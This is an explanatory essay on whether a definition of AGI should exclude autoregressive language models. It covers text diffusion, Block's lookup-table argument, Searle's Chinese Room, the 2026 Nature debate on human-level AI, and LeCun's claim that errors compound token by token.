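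Even models that critics propose as alternatives have an autoregressive description. An energy-based model gives one score to a whole text instead of a probability to each token. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that any such model over token sequences factorises exactly by the chain rule. But computing the exact probability of the next token means adding up the scores of every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ ten-token continuations. An autoregressive model avoids this sum by learning to estimate the result.

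So output order can affect how much work a task takes. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes models that can compute each next-token probability quickly, but for which some problems about complete texts can still be hard to solve exactly. One is finding the most probable complete text. Another is sampling correctly from only those texts that meet some condition, such as ending with a particular word, because even the first token must be chosen according to how likely it is to lead to a text that meets the condition.

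Cao and Vempala use the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" as an example. A program that doesn't have to work from left to right can easily produce true sentences of this form by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and putting the product at the front. A left-to-right program has to write the number first and then factor it, which researchers believe is infeasible when the primes are large enough. But this advantage disappears if a user supplies the number, because both programs then have to factor it.

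We also can't tell from output order whether a system plans. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a model that produces tokens in the usual order but uses possible continuations to choose each one. A reader would see only an ordinary stream of tokens. On several tasks, these models outperformed ordinary transformers that had more parameters. The researchers caution that on some tasks the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than from information in the continuations.

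### Eight hard cases

The first section describes how pretrained base models, chat models, and models with tools and memory work. A reasoning model is a language model that engineers train to write a long chain of thought, by rewarding it when software verifies its final answer.

Reinforcement learning keeps the format of a network's outputs but changes their meaning. For example, *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) treats the score that a language model assigns to each token in its vocabulary as a value, which represents roughly how much reward will follow if the model picks that token. The same scores also determine how likely the model is to pick each token. A base model and a reasoning model can therefore differ only in their training objective.

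Multi-token prediction trains a network with extra outputs that predict the tokens two, three or more places ahead. After training, engineers can discard these outputs or use them to speed up generation. *Future Token Prediction* (2024) describes a way to use such predictions for planning. The software takes the most likely next tokens as candidates, extends each by a few tokens, and adds the probabilities of the extensions to the candidate's score, giving less weight to tokens further ahead. The model still generates one token at a time.

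*Text diffusion* is a bigger change. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a text, from none to all, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write a response, LLaDA starts with only hidden positions and predicts all of them at once. The software keeps some of the predictions, typically the most confident, hides the others again, and repeats the process until the response is complete.

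LLaDA is less different from an autoregressive model than it appears. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, set out a proof that its kind of training loss equals the next-token loss averaged over every possible order of the tokens:

diffusion loss = average over all orders of −[log p(1st token revealed) + log p(2nd | 1st) + … + log p(nth | all the others)]

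The three tokens in "The cat sleeps" can be generated in six orders, such as "sleeps", "the", "cat". An ordinary language model learns only the left-to-right order, whereas a diffusion model learns all six. *DUEL* (2026) identifies the remaining difference as a diffusion model's ability to reveal several tokens in the same step. Counting these simultaneous steps, three tokens can appear in 13 ways instead of six.

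Earlier comparisons mixed output order with network design, since LLaDA's network looks in both directions while GPT-style networks look only backward. Xue and colleagues separated the two by training the same small backward-looking network to predict text either left to right or in any order. The any-order version learned noticeably more slowly at first, perhaps because learning every order is harder and many orders may be uninformative. This version has the network design of an autoregressive model without its output order.

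*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor model that combines left-to-right generation with generation in any order. The software adds a block of hidden positions, fills those positions in any order, and then adds the next block to the right. The model predicts only hidden positions, so it doesn't correct a token that it has already revealed. The objection that a language model can't take back what it has written therefore applies to this model too.

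Results from these models suggest that left-to-right order isn't essential for basic language ability. After pretraining, LLaDA scored 65.9 on MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, against 65.4 for Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and LLaMA3 scored 57.6. The comparison wasn't matched, because LLaMA3 was trained on over six times as much text. LLaDA's successor averaged 63.9 across eight tests before instruction training, against 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction training, it trailed Qwen2.5 by 67.1 to 77.1. Its developers attribute most of this gap to reinforcement learning, which only Qwen2.5 had received, but they haven't tested that explanation.

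All of these models are small, but *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that its diffusion models, which have up to 100 billion parameters, perform competitively with autoregressive counterparts. The diffusion models were converted from pretrained autoregressive models. If the definition of AGI excluded models with an autoregressive output order, this sort of conversion could make a model eligible or ineligible while preserving much of what it had learned.

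*Reasoning in hidden vectors* changes only what happens before the visible output. Ordinarily, a model must turn its final vector into a token before it can continue. Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, feeds that vector back into the network for several steps, so the model can do intermediate work without writing words. Recurrent-depth models instead run the same group of layers repeatedly before each token, and can use more repetitions for harder problems.

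*Vision-language-action models* control robots by turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. Some, like OpenVLA, represent movements as tokens and predict them one by one. Others, like Physical Intelligence's π0, have a separate component that starts with random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements.

The table shows which of these systems the committee's sentence would exclude under each reading.

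| System | Training objective | Output order | Network design | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Chat model after reinforcement learning | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if it only chats |
| Reasoning model trained on checked answers | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if it has no tools |
| Model with tools and persistent memory | Usually allowed | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
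| Multi-token prediction | Allowed, strictly speaking | Usually excluded | Usually excluded | Excluded |
| Text diffusion (LLaDA) | Allowed | Allowed, unless working in blocks counts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reasoning in hidden vectors | Excluded if trained only on next tokens | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Vision-language-action model | Depends on whether movements are tokens | Depends on whether movements are tokens | Depends on whether movements are tokens | Allowed |

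The pretrained base model is the only system that every reading excludes, and hardly anyone would propose a model that only continues text as an AGI. The output-order reading is too broad because it groups a base model with an agent that has months of saved notes, though the two differ in almost everything people care about. The training-objective reading is too narrow because adding one output that predicts two tokens ahead would put a model outside it.

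### Is a language model "just" a next-token predictor?

Philosophers have argued over a similar question, and much of their disagreement also comes from using the same words for different things. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, 2022) is the best-known statement of the "just next-token prediction" view. To the objection that a model that solves new reasoning problems must be doing more than predicting the next token, Shanahan replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He says that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text.

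Shanahan applies this description to the "bare-bones model", which is the network and its trained parameters. He argues that such a model can't have beliefs because it can't check its words against anything. He thinks a larger system that contains the model is at least the right kind of thing to have beliefs, although he denies that a simple chatbot has them. In his view, reinforcement learning from human ratings changes little, because the model still represents the distribution of tokens in human language, slightly skewed toward words that raters approve of.

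Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reply that this kind of reduction has no natural stopping point. One could equally call a language model just a number cruncher, since its network only does arithmetic. They argue that we call it a next-token predictor because engineers optimised the arithmetic for that purpose, so later training should count too. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its maker redesigned it for children. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker never reformulated it for lubrication. In their view, language models are like Play-Doh because companies optimise them to answer questions and give advice.

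By this standard, a base model that people merely use for advice is still just a next-token predictor. Grzankowski and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on later training. If one model is good at answering questions about baseball and another at answering questions about baking, the fact that both predict tokens doesn't explain the difference. Explaining it requires describing what each has learned about how words relate across sentences and paragraphs. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the view that models just predict tokens to the view that evolution is only about genes, which misses how genes work together in a whole organism.

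The second argument is right about explanation, but Shanahan could accept it without giving up his engineering fact. Knowing how a system produces its output is different from knowing why it produces one output rather than another. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues similarly argue in *Large Language Models: The Need for Nuance in Current Debates* (2023) that models learn to represent grammar and meaning in ways that can't be reduced to their training objective. Whether those representations amount to a world model is an empirical question about what is inside the network.

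The first argument conflicts with Shanahan's view, as one of his thought experiments shows. He imagines training a model from scratch using only human ratings, with an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time. The raters would start by rewarding stray fragments like "the cat" and eventually produce something comparable to an ordinary language model. If the two models had identical parameters, Grzankowski and colleagues would apparently have to say that only one is a next-token predictor, because the models' makers optimised them for different purposes. Shanahan says that the final product matters more than how it came about. His approach seems better for a definition of AGI, since two identical machines ought to be equally intelligent.

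Shanahan, whom critics quote most often for the "just" view, has since rejected the dismissive reading of his paper. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. He describes a series of increasingly capable systems: a bare model, a chatbot, a model that can see images, one that can retrieve web pages or run code, and one that controls a robot or avatar. At each step, he thinks, it becomes more appropriate to talk about beliefs. A robot, unlike a chatbot, could walk over to a pot and look inside to find out whether it is full. So he doesn't think calling a model "just" a next-token predictor settles anything about the larger systems built on it.

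In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) similarly distinguishes the pretraining objective from the deployed system. Lin accepts that current language models work by predicting the next token, but thinks this doesn't fully explain what systems built on them can do. For example, giving GPT-4 retrieved search results improved its factual accuracy on one test by 32.6–49.0% compared with the same model without retrieval. This shows that a system can exceed the limits of the model it contains. It doesn't show that the system is intelligent, because the search engine may have supplied the missing knowledge.

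### What a usable exclusion would have to specify

The committee would first have to say which of the four meanings it intends. It would then have to decide whether a model's training history matters once the parameters are fixed, and whether tools and saved notes count as part of the candidate. It would also have to decide whether the phrase excludes mixed designs, such as a model that writes in blocks of 32 tokens or takes five hidden steps before each word.

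It would be simpler for the committee to name the ability or mechanism it thinks is missing than to use the word "autoregressive". For instance, "The system must be able to revise its earlier output" would exclude a bare autoregressive model but could admit the same model with a text editor. It would also exclude a diffusion model that never changes a revealed token. "The system must be able to spend more computation on harder problems before it answers" would admit recurrent-depth models, and the committee would have to decide whether a written chain of thought also satisfies it. An examiner could test both requirements.

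Depending on what the committee meant, the original sentence excludes either nearly every leading system or none of them. Nie, Min and colleagues write that the autoregressive approach currently dominates language models. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use it, the output-order reading would exclude the models inside all three. The network-design reading would also exclude them if their networks are conventional. The training-objective reading would exclude none of them, because their developers use reinforcement learning. The whole-system reading would also exclude none of them, at least when these products can search, run code or save notes.

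Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a system is excluded. Lin discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that avoids politically sensitive topics. Because its developer published the parameters, researchers could tell that some of the censorship comes from the trained model and some from filters in the official app. Lin notes that when a model's parameters are secret, nobody outside the developer can clearly separate the two. An exclusion based on network design or training history would have the same problem, because examiners would have to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

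## Whether inner workings should decide what counts as intelligent

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging machines through conversation, which doesn't require looking inside them. He thought it would be absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use the words, so he replaced the question with what he called the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine does well if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

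Turing didn't claim that a machine must pass this test to think. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, but said this objection needn't trouble us if some machine could play the game well. The dispute is therefore about whether good performance is enough. On the constitutive claim it isn't, because having a certain internal structure is part of being intelligent. On the evidential claim, good performance is only weak evidence of intelligence until we know how the machine achieves it.

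Human judges are a weak point of the test. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and had stock replies for each, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program was only about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 study took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. The judges were presumably reacting to something like the model's style, since being human did not make a participant more likely to be judged human.

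### A machine that looks up its answers

Block aims his main argument at the best behavioural definition he can construct, so the argument doesn't depend on gullible judges. This definition treats conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, including ones no judge ever thinks of making. He says "capacity" so that the definition covers intelligent people who are paralysed or choose to act stupid. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

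He then describes a machine that meets the definition:

1. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is finite because an hour allows only a finite number of keystrokes.
2. The programmers keep only the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
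3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and continues in this way.

The machine replies sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block doesn't think this is true of every machine people design. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to develop it.

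Block also tells a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. His play is brilliant, but he is only passing moves between the grandmasters, who are actually playing each other. Once we know his method, we stop treating his moves as evidence that he is good at chess.

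Block argues that the machine is unintelligent because all it does is search a list, not because any intelligence it shows came from its programmers. It would be just as unintelligent if the same table had come into existence through a cosmic accident. His view, which he calls psychologism, is that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information.

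The program in the previous section that stored three sentences and picked one at random was a tiny version of Block's machine. We could describe the output of either with next-token probabilities. But Block's machine would seem no more intelligent if it printed its stored replies from right to left, so its lack of intelligence has nothing to do with being autoregressive.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

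The vocabulary of a language model gives an idea of how large the table would have to be. With 50,000 possible tokens and conversations of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two of text, the number of possible strings is

50,000^1,000 = 10^(1,000 × 4.699) ≈ 10^4699

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10^1000 sensible conversations. Block suggests a more efficient machine that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, so only the judge's words create new branches. If the judge types half of the tokens, this reduces the number of entries from 10^4699 to about 10^2349, which is still far more than the number of atoms.

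Block estimated that an hour-long test would require a table of 10^1500 conversations, but he replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. Defining intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly makes a claim about a concept, which an imaginary counterexample can refute. For example, we could object to defining knowledge as true belief by imagining someone who believes something true because of a lucky guess, even if no one has ever made that guess. Others object that the table works only for conversations up to some fixed length. Block answers that people have a limit too, because they die.

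The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed repairing the definition by calling a system intelligent if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. He drew on the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had said that the task of intelligence is to avoid such an explosion. Block points out that Dennett's proposal adds a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He also thinks the condition is unclear. People may only postpone the explosion long enough to get through life, and if postponing is enough, some cleverly shortened version of his table might qualify too.

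Block seems right that intelligence doesn't consist in behaviour. If we learned that a machine was looking up its replies in a gigantic list of conversations, we wouldn't credit it with thought, however well it talked. But nobody could build the full list, so a real machine that converses sensibly about whatever we bring up must be doing something else. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of intelligence in our universe.

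### From a lookup table to a learned predictor

Block's argument shows that one way of producing behaviour isn't intelligent. It doesn't establish which ways are, and Block doubts there is only one. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if an engineer had made a different choice at every point in designing them. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that Martians aren't intelligent.

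This makes Block's argument much less useful for defining AGI by a list of components. Derikiants and Mazin, for example, require four particular components, and Block's Martians might have none of them in the form that people do. Block says only that his machine's processing isn't "rich" enough. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but says he wishes he could say more.

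Whether this applies to a language model depends on how much the model resembles the table. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Its training text would divide into 2 billion passages of 1,000 tokens, compared with the 10^1000 conversations that would remain even on the restrictive assumption above. If the model gives sensible replies in conversations that nobody has had before, it must be applying patterns learned from some texts to others. A compact learned predictor is therefore a different kind of machine from Block's, and a definition that excluded lookup tables wouldn't automatically exclude it.

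However, being smaller than the table doesn't make a system intelligent. Weizenbaum's program was tiny, and it could produce new sentences by inserting the user's words into templates. Block thinks a hybrid of stored conversations and tricks like this might do as well as most people in a Turing test, since most people would get bored and stop paying attention. A language model could in principle be a very large hybrid of this kind, with memorised answers to common questions and shallow rules for the rest.

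Millière and Buckner suggest treating the claim that a language model is merely a lookup machine as a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers keep until the evidence counts against it. Animal psychologists have similarly long looked for a simple explanation, such as a reflex, before crediting an animal with reasoning. The assumption is a reasonable starting point because experiments have shown that neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no general principle to learn, and language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. If a model could have memorised the answers to a test, a high score is weak evidence of its ability, as it would be for a student who copied from an answer key.

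Millière and Buckner nevertheless conclude that language models are more than lookup machines, because they can also blend patterns from their training data flexibly enough to produce something new. Novelty alone is weak evidence of this, as Weizenbaum's program shows. The important question is how general the model's learned patterns are. A model that had learned to carry digits could add numbers that never appeared in its training text, but one that had only memorised thousands of sums couldn't. Researchers can investigate this by giving the model new problems or by studying the network itself. The answer depends on what the network has learned, and knowing that it outputs one token at a time isn't enough to determine that.

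### Searle's Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) defends a much stronger conclusion, that a computer can't understand language merely by running a program. He imagines himself locked in a room with a set of rules, written in English, for responding to Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that they take for a native speaker's. Searle is running a program, as a computer would, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

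A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of person, rules and notes might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Block doesn't accept Searle's general conclusion either. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, depending on whether their internal states affect one another the way our mental states do.

Searle's Chinese Room argument is too broad to justify excluding autoregressive models in particular. If Searle is right, a diffusion model doesn't understand language either, and neither does a digital machine with LeCun's world model and planner, because they also run programs.

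### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

These arguments returned in February 2026, when Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, answered yes. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People have general intelligence, and a machine has it if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.
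2. We don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving".
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models meet that standard.

To support the last step, the researchers use three tiers of evidence, according to Johnson. The lowest is adequate conversation. The middle includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the researchers don't require of machines because few people achieve it. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a human-like design or a body. Stephen Hawking, for example, interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

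Chen and colleagues apply this approach even to world models. They say that a system has a world model as long as it can work out how things would go under different conditions, in a passage that the philosopher Ali Hasan quotes in the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Many critics use the term to mean an internal representation that makes such predictions possible. Chen and colleagues define it as the ability itself, so on their account an examiner can find out whether a machine has a world model by asking it questions. Hasan objects that this ignores Searle, whose room could answer such questions too.

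Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the comparison with people in the same discussion. He writes that we never judge people by behaviour alone. We also know that they are human, have ordinary human brains, and aren't secretly reading answers from a phone. We infer that they are intelligent because this best explains everything we know. He compares this to buying fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if you know that someone has been filling the shops with convincing fakes. In his view, it isn't bias to draw different conclusions from the same conversation when one speaker is a person and the other is an engineered product.

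This is a good argument for the evidential claim. A person who explains a proof clearly has probably understood it, partly because few people can memorise thousands of proofs. A language model may have seen the proof many times, so its explanation is weaker evidence. But the difference should shrink as the tests move further from the training data. Maudlin goes further and says that output alone could never be enough, because a lookup table could produce the same output. He adds, citing language models as proof, that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs doesn't have to be bigger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

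In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. We don't fully understand how human minds work, so we have to explain people's behaviour by their intelligence. We do know how language models work, because engineers built them to predict tokens. Vannacci says that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and that to establish AGI we would need evidence of behaviour it can't fully explain.

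There are two problems with this. First, knowing the general principle is different from knowing why a model gives a particular answer. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that we lack a detailed account of how these systems' abilities emerged. Second, Vannacci's standard is too demanding. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of neurons, people would still be intelligent. A complete explanation of how a system works may describe how it is intelligent. Vannacci says AGI isn't impossible in principle, but no machine that people fully understood could meet his condition, whatever its architecture.

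In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus make two objections that are easy to confuse. They say that language models don't perform well enough, because benchmarks are narrow, developers train on material that resembles the benchmarks, and the models remain unreliable on other tasks. This objection is about whether current models meet the standard, not how they work inside. They also say that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to any two systems that behave identically, so it doesn't support judging intelligence by inner workings.

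Their other objection is that very different processes can produce similar outputs. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say this doesn't imply abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task. That is a sensible warning against reading too much into one test. However, the natural way to find out what else the pigeons understand is to give them more tests, such as drawings of people or people seen from behind. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors go too far when they say that behavioural similarity alone "provides no insight" into whether a system can judge, correct errors or generalise, because the pigeons' success with new photographs showed that the birds had learned more than a list of the old ones.

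Several philosophers instead questioned the definition of general intelligence. In the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define it by the cognitive tasks people can do, yet dismiss requiring a body as biased toward humans. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement, their definition seems to include them. Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in novel situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent, but Conner thinks they need to say much more. *Turing cycles*, a blog post on Chen and colleagues' article, makes the more basic objection that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

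### What a difference in process shows

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus base their claim about process partly on an experiment that Quattrociocchi helped to run. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts apply published criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each misclassified about a third.

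Some of the results suggest that the models weren't relying mainly on what the homepages said. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.78 when given only a site's address and 0.86 when given the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models were also more likely to reject reliable sites when those sites leaned right. Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects associations in the training data, where extremist language and misinformation often appear together.

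They then compared 50 Italian volunteers who weren't experts with software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both groups followed the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the site was reliable. The comparison covered the 27 Italian sites that the agents could open.

| | Volunteers | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
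| Agreement with NewsGuard | Close to chance | Identified all unreliable sites, but rejected many reliable ones |
| Criterion usually ranked first | Factual accuracy | Factual accuracy |
| Ownership transparency | Rarely chosen, often ranked last | Consistently in the top three |
| Manipulative language and professional writing | Given more weight | Given less weight |

The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable, so the experiment is a poor example of different processes producing similar outputs. The models had agreed with NewsGuard's experts, and the volunteers agreed with neither. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also say that people often withheld judgment when the evidence was uncertain, while the models gave confident answers. But Loru and colleagues' main results are yes-or-no verdicts and rankings of criteria, which don't measure how confident anyone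 was.

The experiment provides less information about inner workings than its framing suggests. The model's ranking of criteria is also behaviour, and nobody examined the network to find out whether the ranking guided its verdicts. Loru and colleagues say that accuracy "likely" reflects deliberation when people rank it first, and learned word associations when a model does. The same ranking can't establish both interpretations. The agents' ranking is also closer to professional practice than the volunteers', since fact-checkers look into who owns a site. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that results from 50 volunteers, 27 sites and one model may not apply more widely.

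Even if a better experiment confirmed that models judge news sites by reputation and vocabulary while people weigh the evidence, it wouldn't show that the models lack intelligence. Block's Martians also think differently from us, and they are intelligent. But the result would help us predict the models' mistakes. A model that associates right-wing vocabulary with misinformation will misjudge a careful right-wing newspaper, and a model that relies on reputation will be slow to notice when a respected newspaper changes hands and starts inventing stories. If we know how a system reaches its answers, we can better predict which of its successes will carry over to new cases.

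### Would a structural test only measure likeness to people?

That is also the best reason to look inside an AI system before calling it generally intelligent. Two systems with the same test results so far may behave very differently in the next situation, and an hour studying how they work could reveal more than another thousand questions. For example, once we know Jones's method, we can explain his success against two grandmasters and predict that he'll be helpless against only one.

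A defender of behavioural tests can use the same example. Jones's trick fails as soon as someone changes the test, and most shortcuts should fail the same way. Block's table avoids this only because it contains an answer to everything, which is also why nobody could build it. Among machines that could exist, an important difference in process will usually affect behaviour somewhere, and examiners can search for that effect.

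The more serious objection to a structural test is that we don't know which components it should require. Most lists of required components come from human psychology or neuroscience. Because people are the only clear example of general intelligence, it is hard to tell what general intelligence needs from what evolution happened to give humans. A machine that reasoned well but had nothing like a prefrontal cortex would fail a test based on the human brain, and its failure would show only that it was built differently from us.

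Someone could reply that "intelligent" partly means being like us. Block draws on Hilary Putnam's theory that words for natural kinds refer to whatever underlies the typical examples. "Gold" refers to a particular element, so a different metal that looks like gold isn't gold. "Intelligence" might similarly refer to whatever kind of processing goes on in human heads. But we would still have to decide whether that kind includes only brains with human anatomy or anything that learns general principles and applies them to new problems. Block's view of the Martians requires a broad reading. Critics ask what he would say if human minds turned out to be lookup tables. He isn't sure, though he thinks the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against it.

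We don't count Block's table as intelligent, even though it makes no mistakes, because all it does is search a list. Anyone who wants to make a world model or a planner part of the definition would therefore need to explain what it contributes to thought, and not just which mistakes it prevents. They would have to say why a machine that handled new situations as well as we do, but had no such component, would be more like Jones than like the Martians.

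## The argument that errors accumulate with every token

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive language models is a prediction about how well they can perform, so measurements can count against it. That isn't true of the philosophical arguments about lookup tables and Chinese rooms. He presented it in March 2023 at *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, a debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness.

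LeCun pictures the possible answers to a question as a tree that branches at every token. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. If each new token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, then for an answer of n tokens

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, the chance of a correct answer is 90% at 100 tokens, 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. The chance halves roughly every 700 tokens. If e is ten times smaller, the chance still falls to the same levels, but over answers ten times as long.

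In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a lecture at the University of Washington, LeCun (2024) concludes that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In an earlier thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he said that reinforcement learning from human feedback might reduce e but would not stop the exponential decline. The trade publication PPC Land reports that he was still showing the formula in September 2025, with the added words "assuming independence of errors".

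### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three premises:

- The probability of an error is the same at every position.
- Errors are independent of each other.
- A model that has made an error never recovers from it.

If all three hold, the formula is correct, but independence matters less than it seems to. Let e₁ be the probability that the first token leaves the tree of correct answers, e₂ the probability that the second does if the first didn't, and so on. Then the chance of a correct answer is exactly (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ), whether or not errors are independent. The collapse comes from assuming that these probabilities stay above some fixed level. Suppose instead that each token's chance of leaving the tree is 10% divided by the square of its position, which gives 10% for the first token, 2.5%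 for the second and 1.1% for the third. Even very long answers would then be correct about 84% of the time.

Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as leaving the tree. A model might write "3 × 4 = 11. No, that should be 12" and go on to finish a proof correctly. If we accept this proof, the slip never left the tree, because a correct continuation still existed. Then e covers only mistakes that no continuation could repair, and it may be far smaller than the rate of ordinary slips. If we instead count every slip as leaving the tree, e is larger, but the model can return to it. The argument is alarming only if irreparable mistakes are about as common as ordinary slips.

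*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that errors are permanent. Its formal analysis measures the distance between the model's text and a correct text, and assumes that adding tokens to both never reduces that distance. This simplifies the mathematics but rules out self-correction, which critics of LeCun's argument think he has left out.

LeCun objects to models generating output one token after another, not to how they are trained. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise describes snowballing errors as mainly a shortcoming of autoregressive generation.

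### Do all tokens carry the same risk?

Many tokens are almost impossible to get wrong. After "Los Ange", for example, a competent model will write "les". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of tokens in models' chains of thought. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and rises with uncertainty. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The uncertain tokens typically linked one part of the reasoning to the next, while the near-certain ones completed words, pieces of code or mathematical expressions.

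But a model's uncertainty about a token differs from the risk of an error there. The model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when either would do, and it may also give a high probability to a token that makes a statement false. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were involved in planning the solution, and that many of the rest reflected only variations in phrasing.

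Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose replacing LeCun's single error rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and e_key is their error rate. The other n − k tokens have a much lower error rate, e_non, which the researchers expect to approach zero as the context grows. Reliability then depends on the number of key tokens rather than the total number of tokens.

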